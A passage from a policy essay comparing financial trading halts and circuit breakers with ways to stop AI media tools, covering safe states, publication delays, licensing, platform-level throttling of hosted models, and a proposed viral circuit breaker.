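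Each tool needs its own safe state. When a news app switches off its AI summaries, it can show the publisher's original headlines. Switching off live captions can itself be dangerous, because deaf viewers could miss the information in an emergency broadcast. The station might keep faulty captions running with a warning until a human captioner took over. The AI Act leaves the choice of safe state to the designers of high-risk systems.

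A broadcast-style delay would help only if someone used the time to read the text. It would be more useful for newsletters and phone alerts, which a publisher could hold for ten minutes, than for a chatbot.

Finance and media law also differ on whether human approval removes a legal duty. ESMA considers a firm to be trading by algorithm if a computer sets the price, timing or another detail of an order, although some firms may claim otherwise because a trader authorises each order. The firm must therefore still test and monitor the algorithm. Under the EU's labelling rule, by contrast, a publisher need not label AI text that a human has reviewed. A publisher could reasonably follow the financial approach for its own purposes and keep testing a tool even if an editor approves all its output.

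### Where the comparison breaks down

Trading can be halted without anyone deciding what a share is worth, but stopping a media tool usually requires someone to decide whether an item is false or harmful. People often disagree about that. A minister's office might call an AI video deceptive while its maker calls it satire, and a regulator could not settle the disagreement by counting how often people shared the video.

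A mistaken stop also does a different kind of harm in media than in trading. A 15-minute trading halt affects every trader in the market and ends automatically, while an order against one newspaper's AI tool affects only that newspaper and its readers. Such an order could be misused politically in the same way as the proposed US shutdown law, so publishers should hold most of the controls themselves.

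Governments can also require stockbrokers and robotaxi companies to hold a licence, and can withdraw it. Broadcasters need licences because they use public airwaves. Democratic governments generally do not license newspapers, and American courts would be very unlikely to allow it. A publisher that fails to test its AI tools therefore has no licence for a regulator to suspend.

The largest difference is what remains after the stop. Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted shares, but Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount. The firm could therefore measure its loss in money and pay it, whereas a person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake cannot recover every copy. The Fox broadcast raised the same problem before generative AI, because one transmitter controlled the first showing but not the copies.

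### Are platforms and hosted models gateways too?

Supporters of stop controls can answer that much AI media passes through a few companies. The developer of a hosted model can count requests, slow them down or block an account. A few social networks, search engines and app stores carry a large share of what people see. Like the exchange in the Knight case, these companies could serve as a second party able to stop a system when its publisher doesn't notice a problem or won't act.

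This is a good argument for some controls. xAI could have limited how many photographs of people Grok altered in an hour, with a shutdown if the number jumped, without first judging each picture. The argument is weaker for downloadable models and for files shared in private messages. A social network also has less information than an exchange, which can see that a firm is sending duplicate orders. The network can't tell from a post whether a council has closed its library.

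Platforms could still copy the market-wide halt by measuring how fast a post spreads instead of whether it is true. In 2020, researchers at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed a "viral circuit breaker". A platform would temporarily stop recommending a post that was spreading unusually fast so that someone could review it. A limit of 10,000 shares in an hour, for example, would apply to both fake and genuine videos of a bank failing, whoever had posted them.

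That neutrality is an advantage in a political dispute, but it would slow down true reports when people most needed them, such as a wildfire evacuation order. The platform could exempt news agencies and emergency services, but the exemption would also cover false posts by anyone who hacked their accounts. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, far too little to trigger a market-wide halt, and recovered once the agency denied the report.
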